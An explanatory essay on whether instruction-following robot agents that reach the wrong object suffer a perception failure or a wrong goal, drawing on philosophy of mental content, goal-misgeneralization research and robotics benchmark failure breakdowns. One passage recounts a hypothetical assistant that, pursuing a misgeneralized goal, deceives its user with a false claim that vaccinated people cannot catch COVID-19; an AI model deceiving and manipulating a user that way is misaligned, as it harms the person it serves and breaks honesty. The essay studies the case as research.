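Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find an agent's goal by looking inside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, the mouse is still directed toward cheese because its environment partly determines its goal. An agent whose network encodes only "red thing" could likewise have been directed toward the red key while the key was the only red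 thing around.

They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that read the networks' weights failed to identify which task each had learned. This is limited evidence against probes that read activations instead of weights.

### How the description of the task changes the verdict

Suppose again that the agent's network matches the ball to "red key". The agent's walk to the ball can then count as a misreading, the pursuit of a wrong goal or a success, depending on how we describe the task.

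| Description of the task | Verdict on the walk to the ball |
|---|---|
| Reach the object that the words denote | A misreading, because the agent was trying to do this and picked the wrong object |
| Reach this object, meaning the particular red key in the room | A wrong goal, because the agent competently reached a different object |
| Reach whatever matches the learned template for "red key" | A success, because the ball matched |

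Whether the agent succeeded depends on what the designers asked for. They asked for a red key in the ordinary sense of the words, so the learned template can't be the standard. Explaining the failure requires a description of what the agent was pursuing, and the agent's walk fits more than one description.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem for the mouse. It might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. Changing the scene, for example by replacing the cheese with another piece, can rule out some descriptions of its goal, but an observer can always add more detail to those that remain.

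In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposes rating how an agent copes with new situations on two scales, roughly capability and alignment. One reason is that if an agent has the wrong goal, designers may prefer that it become completely confused in a new situation. Mikulik acknowledges that neither scale has an obvious measure. This matters for the agent that misreads the ball, which rates low on capability if capability includes recognizing objects, but high if capability only means getting to where the agent is heading.

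A reader suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward from the agent's behavior in the new situation, then seeing how much training a new agent needs to earn that reward equally well. The misreading agent would still score high on this measure, because the inferred reward would be for reaching the ball.

Other readers of *2-D Robustness* disagreed about a classifier that fails to recognize a panda. One gave it as an example of a pure capability failure. Another asked why it wasn't an objective failure, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A third conceded that almost any failure can be redescribed this way, but thought that doing so goes too far. For instance, when a robot's search is too weak to find a good plan, it is more natural to call that a capability failure. In practice, researchers can often tell the two kinds of failure apart by fine-tuning a system or changing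 its prompt.

### A wrong concept or no concept

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) points out that the phrase "wrong goal" can also cover two different conditions. An AI might pursue "happiness" but have a concept of it that departs from ours in unusual cases. Or it might never have pursued happiness, but instead have had a mixture of other goals that happened to produce the right behavior in training. Soares argues that designers would have to correct the concept in the first case and get the AI to pursue a single concept in the second.

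In the red-key room, one agent might have a concept of "red key" that wrongly includes red balls. Another might have no such concept, only separate tendencies to approach red things, keys and nearby objects, which together led it to the red key in training. Both would walk to the ball. Some readers of Soares's essay saw only a difference of degree, since in both cases the AI has acquired the wrong goal.

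Soares also separates understanding a concept from pursuing it. A capable AI will probably understand what people mean by "happiness", but it won't necessarily pursue that. A robot policy could have the same gap if its backbone can identify a red key when asked but its movements depend on something else.

Much of the discussion that followed concerned the word "misgeneralization". Soares objected that it suggests an agent extended a concept incorrectly, when the agent may never have had the concept. One defender replied that the word refers only to the behavioral goal, which an observer ascribes to a system to predict what it will do. One of the researchers behind Langosco and colleagues' definition called it flawed in many ways but knew of no alternative without comparable flaws. For example, an agent's inner goal might concern things outside the simulated environment, where the reward function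 isn't defined.

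## Perception failure, goal failure or neither: the arguments

The designers told the agent in words to go to the red key, but it walked to the red ball. Definitions based on behavior don't settle whether it misperceived the room or wanted the wrong thing. There are arguments for each answer, and also an argument that some agents do neither. The answer depends largely on what it means to want something under a description.

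### Wanting a red key and wanting this object

Philosophers distinguish two ways to read a sentence about what someone believes or wants. The entry *de re and de dicto* in nLab, an online reference work, uses the example "I believe that the person downstairs is my mother". The de dicto reading ("about what is said") is that the speaker has a hunch that whoever is downstairs is their mother. The de re reading ("about the thing") concerns the person who is actually there, so if that person is the speaker's father, it means the speaker believes, absurdly, that this man is their mother.

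Wanting works the same way. A guest leaving a party wants her own coat and takes an identical one by mistake. De dicto, she wants "my coat", which is a good thing to want, but de re, she is trying to take a particular coat that belongs to somebody else.

An agent that walks to the red ball could be like this guest, with the right goal de dicto (to reach the red key) but the wrong target de re. One common definition of AI alignment uses the de dicto reading, so an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. But the guest has a description in mind that she could check against the coat's label, and the agent's network may contain nothing like such a description.

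### The case for a perception failure

1. The agent's goal is to reach whatever object the words describe.
2. It went to the ball because it took the ball to be that object.
3. Better information about the ball would have sent it to the key.
4. So its goal was right, and its perception failed.

Premise 1 may give the agent too much credit, since "reach what the words describe" is only one of many goals that fit its training. A defender can reply that the agent goes to different objects when the words change, and that a single goal of following the words is a simpler explanation than a separate goal for every instruction. This reply is weak, because an agent that goes to the nearest thing of the named color would also go to different objects when the words change. It would be better evidence if the agent treated its own reading of the words as possibly wrong.

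Premise 2 assumes that the agent has an internal state that means "red key" and that the ball triggered it by mistake. Perhaps the state means something that includes red balls too, in which case the agent made no mistake about the ball. Answering this objection requires a theory of what internal states mean, and philosophers have proposed several.

Premise 3 is too easy to satisfy if "information" includes more training, because enough training would remove almost any error. Even an agent that wants red things would go to the key after enough retraining. The defender should therefore keep the network's weights fixed and change only what the agent can find out during the episode.

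A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose an agent scores each object by

score(object) = Σ_k P(k | view) · V(k)

where P(k | view) is how likely the agent thinks it is that the object is of kind k, and V(k) is how much it values reaching that kind. One agent values only red keys, at 1, and is 90% sure that the ball is a red key. Another knows that the ball is a ball but values red balls at 0.9. Both give the ball a score of 0.9. If the real key is far away and scores only 0.7, both walk to the ball. A closer look that reveals a ball lowers the first agent's score for it to nearly zero and leaves the second agent's at 0.9.

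### What a state means when the wrong object triggers it

If a group of units in the agent's network turns on for both red keys and red balls, the agent could be misrepresenting balls as keys, or the units could correctly represent "key or red ball".

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984, and it is now known as the disjunction problem. It affects theories that explain what a thought is about by what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees a fox in poor light and thinks "dog". If a thought is about whatever causes it, and both dogs and foxes cause this one, then it means "dog or fox" and the person was right. Such a theory can't explain how a thought could be mistaken, because anything that triggers the thought by mistake becomes part of its meaning.

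Fred Dretske suggested in 1981 that a state acquires its meaning during learning, after which other things can trigger it falsely. Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered a learner's "dog" state during learning if one had come by, so the learner might have learned "dog or fox" instead. The red-key room has the same problem. It never contained a red ball, but an agent that had learned to go to red things would have gone to one if it had appeared at any point in training.

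Philosophers in this debate can't give the natural answer, that the teacher meant dogs, because they want to explain how meaning arises from physical facts, and a teacher's intention already has a meaning. Designers can appeal to their own intentions, but those only determine what the agent should do, not what its internal state represents.

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske proposed that a state means what it has the function of indicating. Cummins (1989) quotes Dretske's main example in the chapter *Covariance III*. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, following the field takes them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have reversed magnets, so one moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Its magnet misrepresented where the oxygen-free water was if its function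 is to indicate that water, but worked perfectly if its function is to indicate the magnetic field.

The same choice arises for the agent. Its units misrepresent the ball if their function is to indicate the red key, but represent it correctly if their function is to indicate redness, which led to the key in training.

Dretske thought the choice had a clear answer only in more complex systems. If a creature can detect the same thing in several ways and keeps learning new ones, there is no fixed set of cues that its state could be about instead of the thing itself. On this view, an agent that recognizes keys by their outline or their rattle, and can learn further signs, is more plausibly looking for keys than one that relies on redness. Cummins counts this as progress but says that it doesn't address the disjunction problem. If mice and shrews both trigger a state, having more ways to detect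 them doesn't settle whether the state means "mouse" or "mouse or shrew". Stich also doubts that indication and function can yield meanings as precise as Dretske needs.

Fodor's own solution is to determine which connection depends on the other. Shrews trigger "mouse" only because they look like mice. If mice stopped triggering it, shrews would stop too, but a person could learn to tell shrews from mice, and mice would still trigger it. The state therefore means "mouse". Cummins replies that the result depends on how one imagines the connection breaking. If the mousy look no longer triggers the state, neither animal triggers it, but if a disease disfigures mice, shrews still do.

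For an agent that relies only on redness, Fodor's criterion doesn't favor "red key". As the network stands, red keys and red balls trigger the state in the same way, so neither connection is more basic. "Red key" is a more plausible reading if the network already distinguishes the two shapes, because it could then lose its response to balls and keep its response to keys.

Two other theories imply opposite conclusions about the ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates them with a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan argues that what the frog's perceptual state means depends on what has to be true for the response to do its job. Snapping feeds the frog only if there is food, so the state means "frog food". Karen Neander focuses instead on what the frog's visual system can respond to. It can't detect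 nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so, and the state is about a small, dark, moving thing.

| Theory | Frog that snaps at a drifting pellet | Agent that detects only redness and goes to the red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan: what the response needs in order to succeed | Misrepresents the pellet as food | Misrepresents the ball as the red key, since only the key earned reward |
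| Neander: what the detector can respond to | Sees the pellet correctly | Sees the ball correctly, as something red |

Premise 2 of the perception argument therefore holds for this agent on Millikan's theory but fails on Neander's. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which proposes a new one, says that some of the most important objections to such theories still lack a satisfactory answer after thirty years.

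An agent that goes to red balls every time may be misperceiving the balls rather than pursuing red ones, because perceptual errors can be consistent. Mendelovici (2012) discusses such errors in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. If objects turned out to have no colors, for example, our experience of color would be wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for errors of this kind.

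The agent's units may also activate when the agent has made no mistake. A note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories points out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog without falsely believing that one is present. The words "red key" could activate the agent's units in the same way before it has seen anything. To show that the agent mistook the ball for the key, researchers would have to show that the ball caused the activity.

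W. V. Quine described a more radical kind of uncertainty in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing can't settle which is meant, because wherever one is present, so are the others. The red ball is an easier case, since one new room is enough to tell "red thing" from "red key". A test in a room can't distinguish an agent that pursues a key from one that pursues the undetached parts of a key, but this needn't worry a designer, because both would go to the same place.

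### The case for a wrong goal

1. The words affect the agent's behavior only through what it learned to pick out in response to them.
2. What it learned to pick out is what it pursues.
3. An agent that pursues something other than what its designers asked for has the wrong goal.
4. So an agent that learned to pick out red things when it hears "red key" has the wrong goal.

One objection to premise 1 is that people often use words for things they can't reliably pick out. Many philosophers hold that "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew its chemistry, because speakers meant whatever the stuff really was. But such deference has to affect what speakers do. People who meant "whatever water really is" would change their minds after hearing from a chemist. A network trained only to turn images and words into movements may have no equivalent of this deference.

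Fluency with words doesn't ensure that a system connects them to the right objects. *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, an essay written partly as a dialogue, considers a system that takes a goal in ordinary language and talks to itself to form a plan. One speaker insists that nothing necessarily ties the words in such a system to the things they usually refer to. A model could write a sensible plan for fetching "the red key" while the part that moves the robot connects the phrase to a ball.

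Premise 2 confuses what someone wants with the signs they use to find it. Cummins imagines a girl called Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has learned to catch them by practicing on shrews, and she wouldn't recognize a mouse if she saw one. She wants a mouse even though she picks out shrews. The reply is that, besides how to catch mice, Broomhilda knows that only mice work in the potion, so she has a reason to throw back a shrew if someone tells her what it is. An agent whose only connection to keys is its habit of approaching red things has no such reason.

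The difference between a target and its signs also matters for AI systems meant to learn what people want. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values concern things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. To help people, an AI has to work out what in the world their concepts correspond to, but a concept may correspond to nothing, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

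Wentworth adds that behavior depends only on a person's estimates of these things, so it can't reveal errors in those estimates. This supports the objection to premise 2, because an agent that wants the key and one that wants the ball can act alike. It also limits the objection, because the agent's internal "red key" might correspond only to a mixture of redness, nearness and a position on the left. In that case, there may be no fact about whether the agent really wants the key.

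Premise 3 could turn every misperception into a wrong goal. If an agent wears tinted glasses and goes to a blue key that looks red, one could say that its goal is to reach things that look red through the glasses. A defender of the premise can avoid this by counting only what the agent pursues when it can see well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general difficulty with this move, since the defender has to say which conditions are good without assuming the answer. This is less of a worry for the agent in the red-key test room. If it still goes to the ball in bright light, at close range and with a clean camera, it is hard to blame the viewing conditions.

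### The case for neither

1. An error is a failure of perception or of goal only if what the agent takes the object to be is separate from what it is aiming for.
2. Some policies contain no such separation.
3. So their errors are neither.

In terms of the scoring formula, some policies may store only the final score of 0.9, with no record of whether it came from a 90% belief and a value of 1 or from certainty and a value of 0.9.

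Premise 1 conflicts with behavioral definitions such as Shah and colleagues', which don't require an agent to represent its goal. Such definitions are useful for predicting what a system will do, but they assign the same goal to both of the agents that walked to the ball with a score of 0.9, even though only one of them would turn around after a closer look. The premise is about the narrower question of why the agent went to the ball.

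Premise 2 is only about some policies, so it survives the objection that a network can develop the separation without anyone designing it. Grant and colleagues, for example, changed which task a robot policy performed by editing its activations, while the policy kept using its camera to guide the arm. Some of its task information was therefore separate from some of its scene information. Because this can happen, researchers have to examine each policy before applying the argument to it.

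Similarly, the frog's internal state both registers that something is there and triggers the snap. Millikan calls states that describe and direct at the same time "pushmi-pullyu representations". David Papineau argued in 1998 that the states of a creature without separate beliefs and desires have no determinate meaning, but he had abandoned that position by 2016. Greater intelligence does not guarantee a clear division between the two roles either. Soares, in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, says he is not assuming that a practical AI will be organized around a single objective in a "goal slot".

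Finally, accepting the conclusion seems to mean giving up a useful distinction. Even if a policy has no beliefs or aims, some of its errors go away when the camera improves and others only when the training changes. Someone who accepts the argument can keep this distinction by using "perception failure" as shorthand for an error that better input would fix, without claiming anything about what the agent believed.

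### Four agents in the same room

Four imagined agents can help test the arguments. Each is told to "go to the red key" in the test room, which has a green box on the left, a red ball and a blue key nearby, and a red key farthest away.

The first agent wears glasses that make blue things look red. It sees two red keys and goes to the nearer one, which is really blue. The perception argument fits this agent well because it has the right goal, mistakes the blue key for a red one, and goes to the right place once the glasses are removed.

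The second agent's teacher deliberately swapped the color words, so the agent calls blue things "red" and red things "blue". It also goes to the blue key. Its eyesight is perfect, so this isn't a failure of perception in the ordinary sense. If it is trying to do what the speaker means, it has the right goal de dicto and a false belief about English. If "red" simply sends it to blue things, the goal argument applies.

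These two agents respond the same way to this instruction but differently to a request without color words, such as "the key that matches the ball". The agent with the glasses sees a red ball and two red keys, so it still goes to the nearer key, which is actually blue. The agent with the swapped vocabulary sees which key matches and goes to the red one.

The third agent correctly sorts keys into one tray and balls into another, but it brings the red ball when someone asks it to fetch the red key. It can tell the objects apart and connects the word "key" to keys, at least while sorting. The perception argument looks weak here, and the goal argument fits the fetching well. The perception argument could still hold if the agent sorts objects at close range but fetches them from across the room, where a ball and a key look more alike. Testing both tasks at the same distance would rule this out.

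The last agent always goes left and arrives at the green box. It could do this without registering the key, the ball or the words. The first premise of the perception argument is false here, because the words don't affect what the agent does. Saying that the agent has the goal of going left predicts its behaviour no better than saying "it turns left". Of the four agents, this one is the clearest case for "neither". The robot policies that moved the smallest block first even when Li and colleagues asked for the largest are similar, although they had to find the smallest block.

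### Three working tests

The four agents suggest three questions that researchers can ask without first settling what a goal is.

| Agent | Does the error recur across tasks that use the same word? | Does correcting the percept correct the behavior? | Does the agent change course when told of its mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted glasses | Yes, and in tasks that don't use the word but depend on color | Yes | Yes, if it can use what it is told |
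| Swapped vocabulary | Yes, but not in tasks without color words | No | Yes, if it is trying to do what the speaker means |
| Sorts keys, fetches balls | No, only when fetching | No | No, since it can already tell that the ball is a ball |
| Always goes left | It goes left in every task, whatever the word | No | No |

To see whether an error recurs across tasks, researchers need tasks that share a word but require different movements, such as fetching a key, pointing to a key and putting a key away. An error in all of them suggests a fault in something the tasks share, which could be the agent's vision or its understanding of the word. An error in only one suggests a fault in how that task uses the information. This test is harder to apply to robots, because a robot's policy may be unable to do the other tasks.

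Correcting the percept means changing what the agent can tell about an object without changing the object itself. Painting the red ball green would not distinguish an agent that wants red things from one that had mistaken the ball for a key, because both would then ignore it. Moving the camera closer or improving the light is better, because it may let the agent recognize the ball. If the agent still goes to the ball, researchers need to check that the better view changed anything inside the network, since an encoder that can't represent the difference between balls and keys won't benefit from it.

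Telling the agent about its mistake is the hardest test to run well. "No, the other one" is a new instruction, and an agent can obey it without understanding that it made a mistake. "The thing in front of you is a ball" is better because it states a fact and leaves the agent to work out that it went to the wrong object. But an agent that never learned to use such remarks will carry on regardless of its goal, so failing the test is weak evidence about that goal unless the agent uses corrections in other situations.

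Shah and colleagues describe an agent that fails a test of this kind. It had to visit colored spheres in an initially unknown order, and in training it could follow a partner that visited them in the correct order. In the test, the partner used a wrong order, and the agent kept following it. The agent received its own reward as an observation at every step and could in principle have noticed that it was losing points, so the perception argument is weak here. But it may never have learned what a run of negative rewards implied, because its partner had always been reliable in training.

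The tests can also produce mixed results. When Abbas and Seraj's robot reached for a Rubik's cube instead of a yellow block, one part of the network clearly distinguished the two objects, while the part that produced the movements barely did. Whether such a robot "knew" that it was reaching for the wrong object depends on which part of the network one examines.

### What the verdict changes

The diagnosis matters mainly because designers can use it to decide what to try first. The agent with the tinted glasses needs a better camera or encoder, and new demonstrations would help it little. The agent with the swapped vocabulary needs examples that connect the color words to the right colors. An agent that sorts well and fetches badly already has the knowledge, so its training should include fetching tasks in which a ball of the right color earns no reward. The agent that always goes left needs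 training in rooms where different words lead to different places.

If designers can't tell which fault an agent has, they can try to make the agent respond to the uncertainty. Shah and colleagues discuss training a system to keep several rules that all fit the training data and to defer to a person when the rules conflict. An agent that kept both "go to the red thing" and "go to the red key" would stop and ask when it saw a red ball. But many rules fit any set of data, so an agent that acts only when they all give the same answer may ask far too often.

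The type of failure also affects what happens as agents become more capable. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to fetch an object, chooses the wrong one half the time, and completes 30% of its attempts whichever object it has chosen. It delivers 15 wrong objects. If practice raises the completion rate to 90% but the agent still chooses wrongly half the time, it delivers 45. If better vision also cuts the wrong choices to 10%, it delivers 9. Greater skill therefore reduces the harm if the ability that was at fault also improves, and otherwise increases it.

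The agent that followed the bad guide shows how competence can make things worse. It navigated well from one wrong sphere to the next and ended with a large negative score, while an agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant that learned to book restaurants for a woman named Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant understands the request, but its goal is to arrange meetings in restaurants, so it talks her into going by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. A less capable assistant with the same goal would have done less harm. Better information wouldn't help, since the assistant already knows what she wants and uses what it knows about her to change her mind.

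The agent with the swapped vocabulary could have a perception failure or a goal failure. If it is trying to do what people mean, greater intelligence should help it work out from their puzzled reactions that it has "red" and "blue" reversed. But greater intelligence will only help it reach blue things if the word "red" simply makes it pursue them.

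## Finding the faulty part in modular and end-to-end systems

Building an agent from separate parts can make a wrong choice easier to trace. In a modular pipeline, one part detects objects, another chooses the referent and a third carries out the movement. Each passes on its result in a form people can read, so after a failure a designer can look back through the results for the first wrong one.

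### What each stage records

Suppose such a pipeline receives the instruction "go to the red key" in the test room and stops at the red ball. Its records might look like this:

| Stage | What it does | What it recorded | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds the objects and their positions | Objects 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Describe | Labels each object | 1: green box; 2: red key; 3: blue key; 4: red key | No, object 2 is a ball |
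| Choose | Picks the object that fits the instruction | Object 2, the nearer red key | Yes, given the labels |
| Plan | Works out a route | A route to object 2 | Yes |
| Move | Follows the route | Stopped at object 2 | Yes |

The first wrong entry is the label. If the labels had been right and the pipeline had still chosen object 2, the fault would be in the choice. If it had chosen object 4 and still ended at the ball, the fault would be in the route or the movement.

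Real systems often merge some of these stages. The service robot in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) gives a phrase to SAM 3, an image model that searches the image for anything that fits. When the search returns nothing, the robot's records can't show whether the model missed the object or failed to connect it to the phrase.

SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an influential early system that separated reasoning from movement. Its robot had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a particular object. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a separately trained part estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it in the current scene. The robot used the skill with the highest product:

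score(skill) = P(useful | instruction) × P(success | skill, scene)

If the robot chose a strange skill, its designers could see which of the two scores led to the choice. But the language model didn't see the scene. If the robot chose "pick up the apple" and then reached for an orange, the error was inside the skill, and the designers couldn't detect it from the scores.

### A reasoning model that directs an action policy

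Newer systems give the reasoning model a view of the scene. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboHarness-Zero, in which GPT-6 Astra supervises Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a policy that controls a simulated kitchen robot. The policy receives the full instruction and moves the robot, while GPT-6 Astra checks the camera images at intervals. If the robot stalls or handles the wrong object, GPT-6 Astra usually rewords the instruction first. If that doesn't help, it can briefly move the arm itself. Over 200 scenes, supervision raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%.

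The researchers had earlier examined 193 of the policy's 893 failures without supervision. They estimate that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of all its failures, lost track of the order or progress of the task in 19%, and failed at physical execution in 53%. In most of the rest, it ran out of time while still making progress.

One episode shows how the separation helps locate an error. When instructed to get a tool for peeling a cucumber, the robot picked up a knife. GPT-6 Astra then told the policy to place "the green-handled peeler" on the cutting board, but the policy still delivered the knife. The policy completed the task only after GPT-6 Astra guided the gripper to the peeler. The reworded instruction was correct, so the remaining error was in the policy.

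A robot can succeed under supervision without the supervisor having repaired anything. RoboHarness-Zero succeeded in 37 scenes where the policy had failed alone, but in ten of them GPT-6 Astra had changed neither the instruction nor the movements. Nine of those ten also succeeded when the researchers repeated the original instruction at intervals, without a supervising model. Shen and colleagues therefore don't credit these ten to GPT-6 Astra. In 23 of the other scenes, after GPT-6 Astra intervened, the robot completed the step on which it had stalled, and in 12 of these a change of wording was enough. In those 12, the policy evidently had the necessary skill, and the original wording was probably part of the problem.

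### Three ways to assign blame

Researchers can label the earliest error that a system did not recover from, replace one part with a perfect one, or compare a part's output with the correct output.

An invented pipeline shows how labeling and replacement can give different answers. It detects the requested object in 95% of episodes. Once it has detected the object, it chooses it 90% of the time, and once it has chosen it, it grasps it 85% of the time. The success rate is

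0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 73%

| Part | Share of episodes in which it fails first | Success rate if this part were perfect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.0% | 77% | 3.8 points |
| Choice | 9.5% | 81% | 8.1 points |
| Grasp | 12.8% | 86% | 12.8 points |

Detection fails first in 5.0% of episodes, but perfect detection would raise the success rate by only 3.8 points, because in some of those episodes the pipeline would still choose the wrong object or lose its grip. The labels record which part failed first in each episode, while replacing a part with a perfect version estimates how much repairing it would improve the success rate.

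Sikarwar and colleagues used replacement when they gave their grid-world network the target's location. In one test in *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark in which robots place up to ten objects in one task, the simulator takes over planning. It supplies the correct list of steps, continuously checks whether the current step is complete, and has the policy retry it if necessary. The remaining failures come from the policy or from lack of time. Researchers can also make a part worse on purpose. In *HiVLA* (2026), a planner gives the action policy an instruction and a box around the target in the image. When the researchers corrupted some of the instructions, success fell in proportion, as multiplying the parts' success rates would predict.

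Checking a part's output requires knowing the correct output. *LADDER* reports that vision-language models split instructions into the correct steps up to 93.1% of the time, but track the state of the scene correctly at most 70.8% of the time. These scores measure how often a part is wrong, but not how much its errors affect the task. State tracking seems to be the weaker part of the reasoning, yet a mistake about an object the robot has already finished with may do no harm. A system can also fail even when one of its parts is always right. The service robot's planner produced a correct plan for all ten test tasks, but the robot fully completed only six.

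### When errors interact

The arithmetic for the invented pipeline assumes that its parts fail independently. Suppose instead that 15 of every 100 rooms are cluttered. The gripper can't grasp the object in any of those 15, and the detector misses it in five of them. In the other 85 rooms, both parts always work. Detection still works in 95% of rooms and grasping in 85%, and the pipeline still makes the right choice 90% of the time. But the success rate is now 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%, and perfect detection would not raise it, because the gripper would fail in every room where the detector had. Labeling each failed episode by its earliest error would still attribute 5% of episodes to detection.

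Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a detector always swaps "red" and "blue", and the part that chooses the object was trained on the detector's output. That part has learned to pick the object labeled "blue" when the instruction asks for a red one, so the system works. Replacing only the detector with a perfect one would make the agent go to the wrong color every time.

How reliable a part appears can depend on what directs it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tests one action policy with two different reasoning models. Failures of the action policy accounted for 13% with the weaker reasoning model and 9% with the stronger one. Chance could explain this difference, but so could clearer instructions or easier steps from the stronger model.

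*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) shows that multiplying success rates for separate abilities can poorly predict how often real systems succeed when they need both. Its benchmark, Mind2Act World, has ten simulated tasks that mainly require memory and reasoning, ten that mainly require precise or timely movement, and ten that require both. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot through motion tools, succeeded in 52.7% of reasoning episodes and 39.0% of movement episodes. If each combined task required one independent success of each kind, multiplying these rates would predict 20.5% success, but GPT-6 Astra achieved 12.0%. π0.5 succeeded in 3.6% of combined episodes, compared with a predicted 0.4%. Its successes came mostly from easy versions of two tasks, where it had little to remember. The combined tasks are also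 longer and have different content, so GPT-6 Astra's shortfall doesn't prove that it has trouble combining the two abilities.

### Published breakdowns and their rules

Mind2Act World has 21 failure codes. Each failed episode gets the code for the first error from which the system could not recover. Choosing the wrong object counts as a reasoning error, while choosing the right object but failing to hold it counts as an execution error. Misrecognizing an object or color and misunderstanding the goal have separate codes, but the summary figures group them together.

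| System | Failed episodes | Perception and reasoning | Execution | Checking and responding to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5, a VLA | 8,470 | 27.7% | 41.4% | 6.1% |
| InternW0, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change | 8,220 | 32.8% | 37.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 589 | 30.4% | 55.3% | 7.1% |

The remaining failures are stalls, timeouts and unclear cases.

The evidence available for each episode can affect these shares. Fixed rules applied to the simulator's records settle 22% to 38% of the failures, depending on the system. A language model judges the rest from video and logs, and people decide the uncertain cases. For G0.5, 44.9% of the failures settled by the rules were labeled as perception and reasoning, compared with 27.7% of all failures. A misremembered item is easier to detect in the simulator's records than a fault in movement is in video. Huang and colleagues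 say their labels classify failures but do not test what caused them. They plan to test causes by giving a system the information it should have remembered, or by letting it use scripted skills for the movements.

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, identify the faulty part in a system whose parts are much more clearly separated. A vision-language model first explores a simulated home and builds a list of facts, such as that an apple is inside the fridge, with each name tied to a particular object. The agent adds a relation such as "inside the fridge" only after confirming it from several viewpoints or by successfully handling the object. A language model then plans from the list without seeing any images, and a formal model of the available actions blocks every step whose conditions don't hold. Every plan is therefore executable if the formal model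 is right and each name is tied to the right object.

Across three model sizes, this agent succeeded in 90.3% to 99.5% of tasks in two simulators. Averaged over the three sizes, it failed to build a correct list in 2.3% of tasks in one simulator and 4.5% in the other. In the second simulator, it had a usable list but still missed the goal in only 1.0% of tasks. Some failures occurred because the model overlooked a small object, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop, or ran out of time to search.

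The agent only chose actions such as "grab", and the simulators carried them out, so these figures don't measure grasping. The error labels also differ between systems. If the agent ties a name to the wrong object, the error counts as a failure to build the list. If an ordinary vision-language model that chooses one action at a time requests an action on the wrong object, the error falls under a separate category called "grounding". Albinhassan and colleagues found that 39.8% of the ordinary models' tasks in the second simulator failed at grounding, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the agent's 4.5%.

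Even when a system has no separate parts, most or all of its failures can clearly fall under one label. Xu and colleagues gave a real robot two tasks in one instruction, such as putting a tea bag in a box and closing it, then placing a pepper on a blue plate. π0.5 failed all 20 trials, and the researchers attributed every failure to language. Twelve were errors about which task to do, such as doing the wrong task or switching at the wrong time, and eight were errors about the object or destination within a task. Their own policy succeeded in 13 trials, and only one of its seven failures was physical.

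Another comparison supports blaming language in general. When the researchers gave the same kinds of task one at a time, π0.5 did about as well as their policy, so it could evidently make the movements. The division into 12 and 8 is less certain. In one trial, the robot put the objects from both tasks into the box and stopped. It could have treated the whole instruction as a single task, or understood both tasks but used the wrong destination for the pepper. The label describes only what an observer saw, so we can't tell from it which happened.

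Some published categories cover both misreading the scene and misunderstanding the task. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), for example, labels both "state mismatch".

### Partial boundaries inside an end-to-end policy

An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that maps images and an instruction directly to actions. No layer has to finish identifying the red key before another starts planning, so researchers can't simply replace its object detection with a perfect version. They also can't check its activations against the truth until they work out what those activations represent. Jin and colleagues work around these problems with a separate target-finding model, and Grant and colleagues do so by editing activations.

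Most VLAs do have a partial boundary between the vision-language backbone and the part that generates movements. Xu and colleagues compare three versions of it. In designs like GR00T, the movement part receives only the output of the backbone's last layer, so researchers can examine everything that crosses the boundary in one place. In designs like π0.5, the two parts exchange information at every layer. Xu and colleagues' own design also connects many layers, but it adds a learned gate at each connection:

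input to layer i + 1 = output of layer i + g_i × (backbone features at level i)

Here the gate g_i is a number between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, little from that level gets through. The features may still identify the wrong object even if the gate is near 1.

Developers can also separate the parts during training only. In π0.5, errors in the predicted movements don't change the backbone's weights, which protects what the backbone learned about language. This separation doesn't create a readable record, because information still passes to the movement part when the robot acts. It may also not improve instruction following by itself. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests with unfamiliar objects, the success rate was 56% when they trained both parts together, 58% when they protected the backbone, and 74% when they also pretrained the movement part without instructions.

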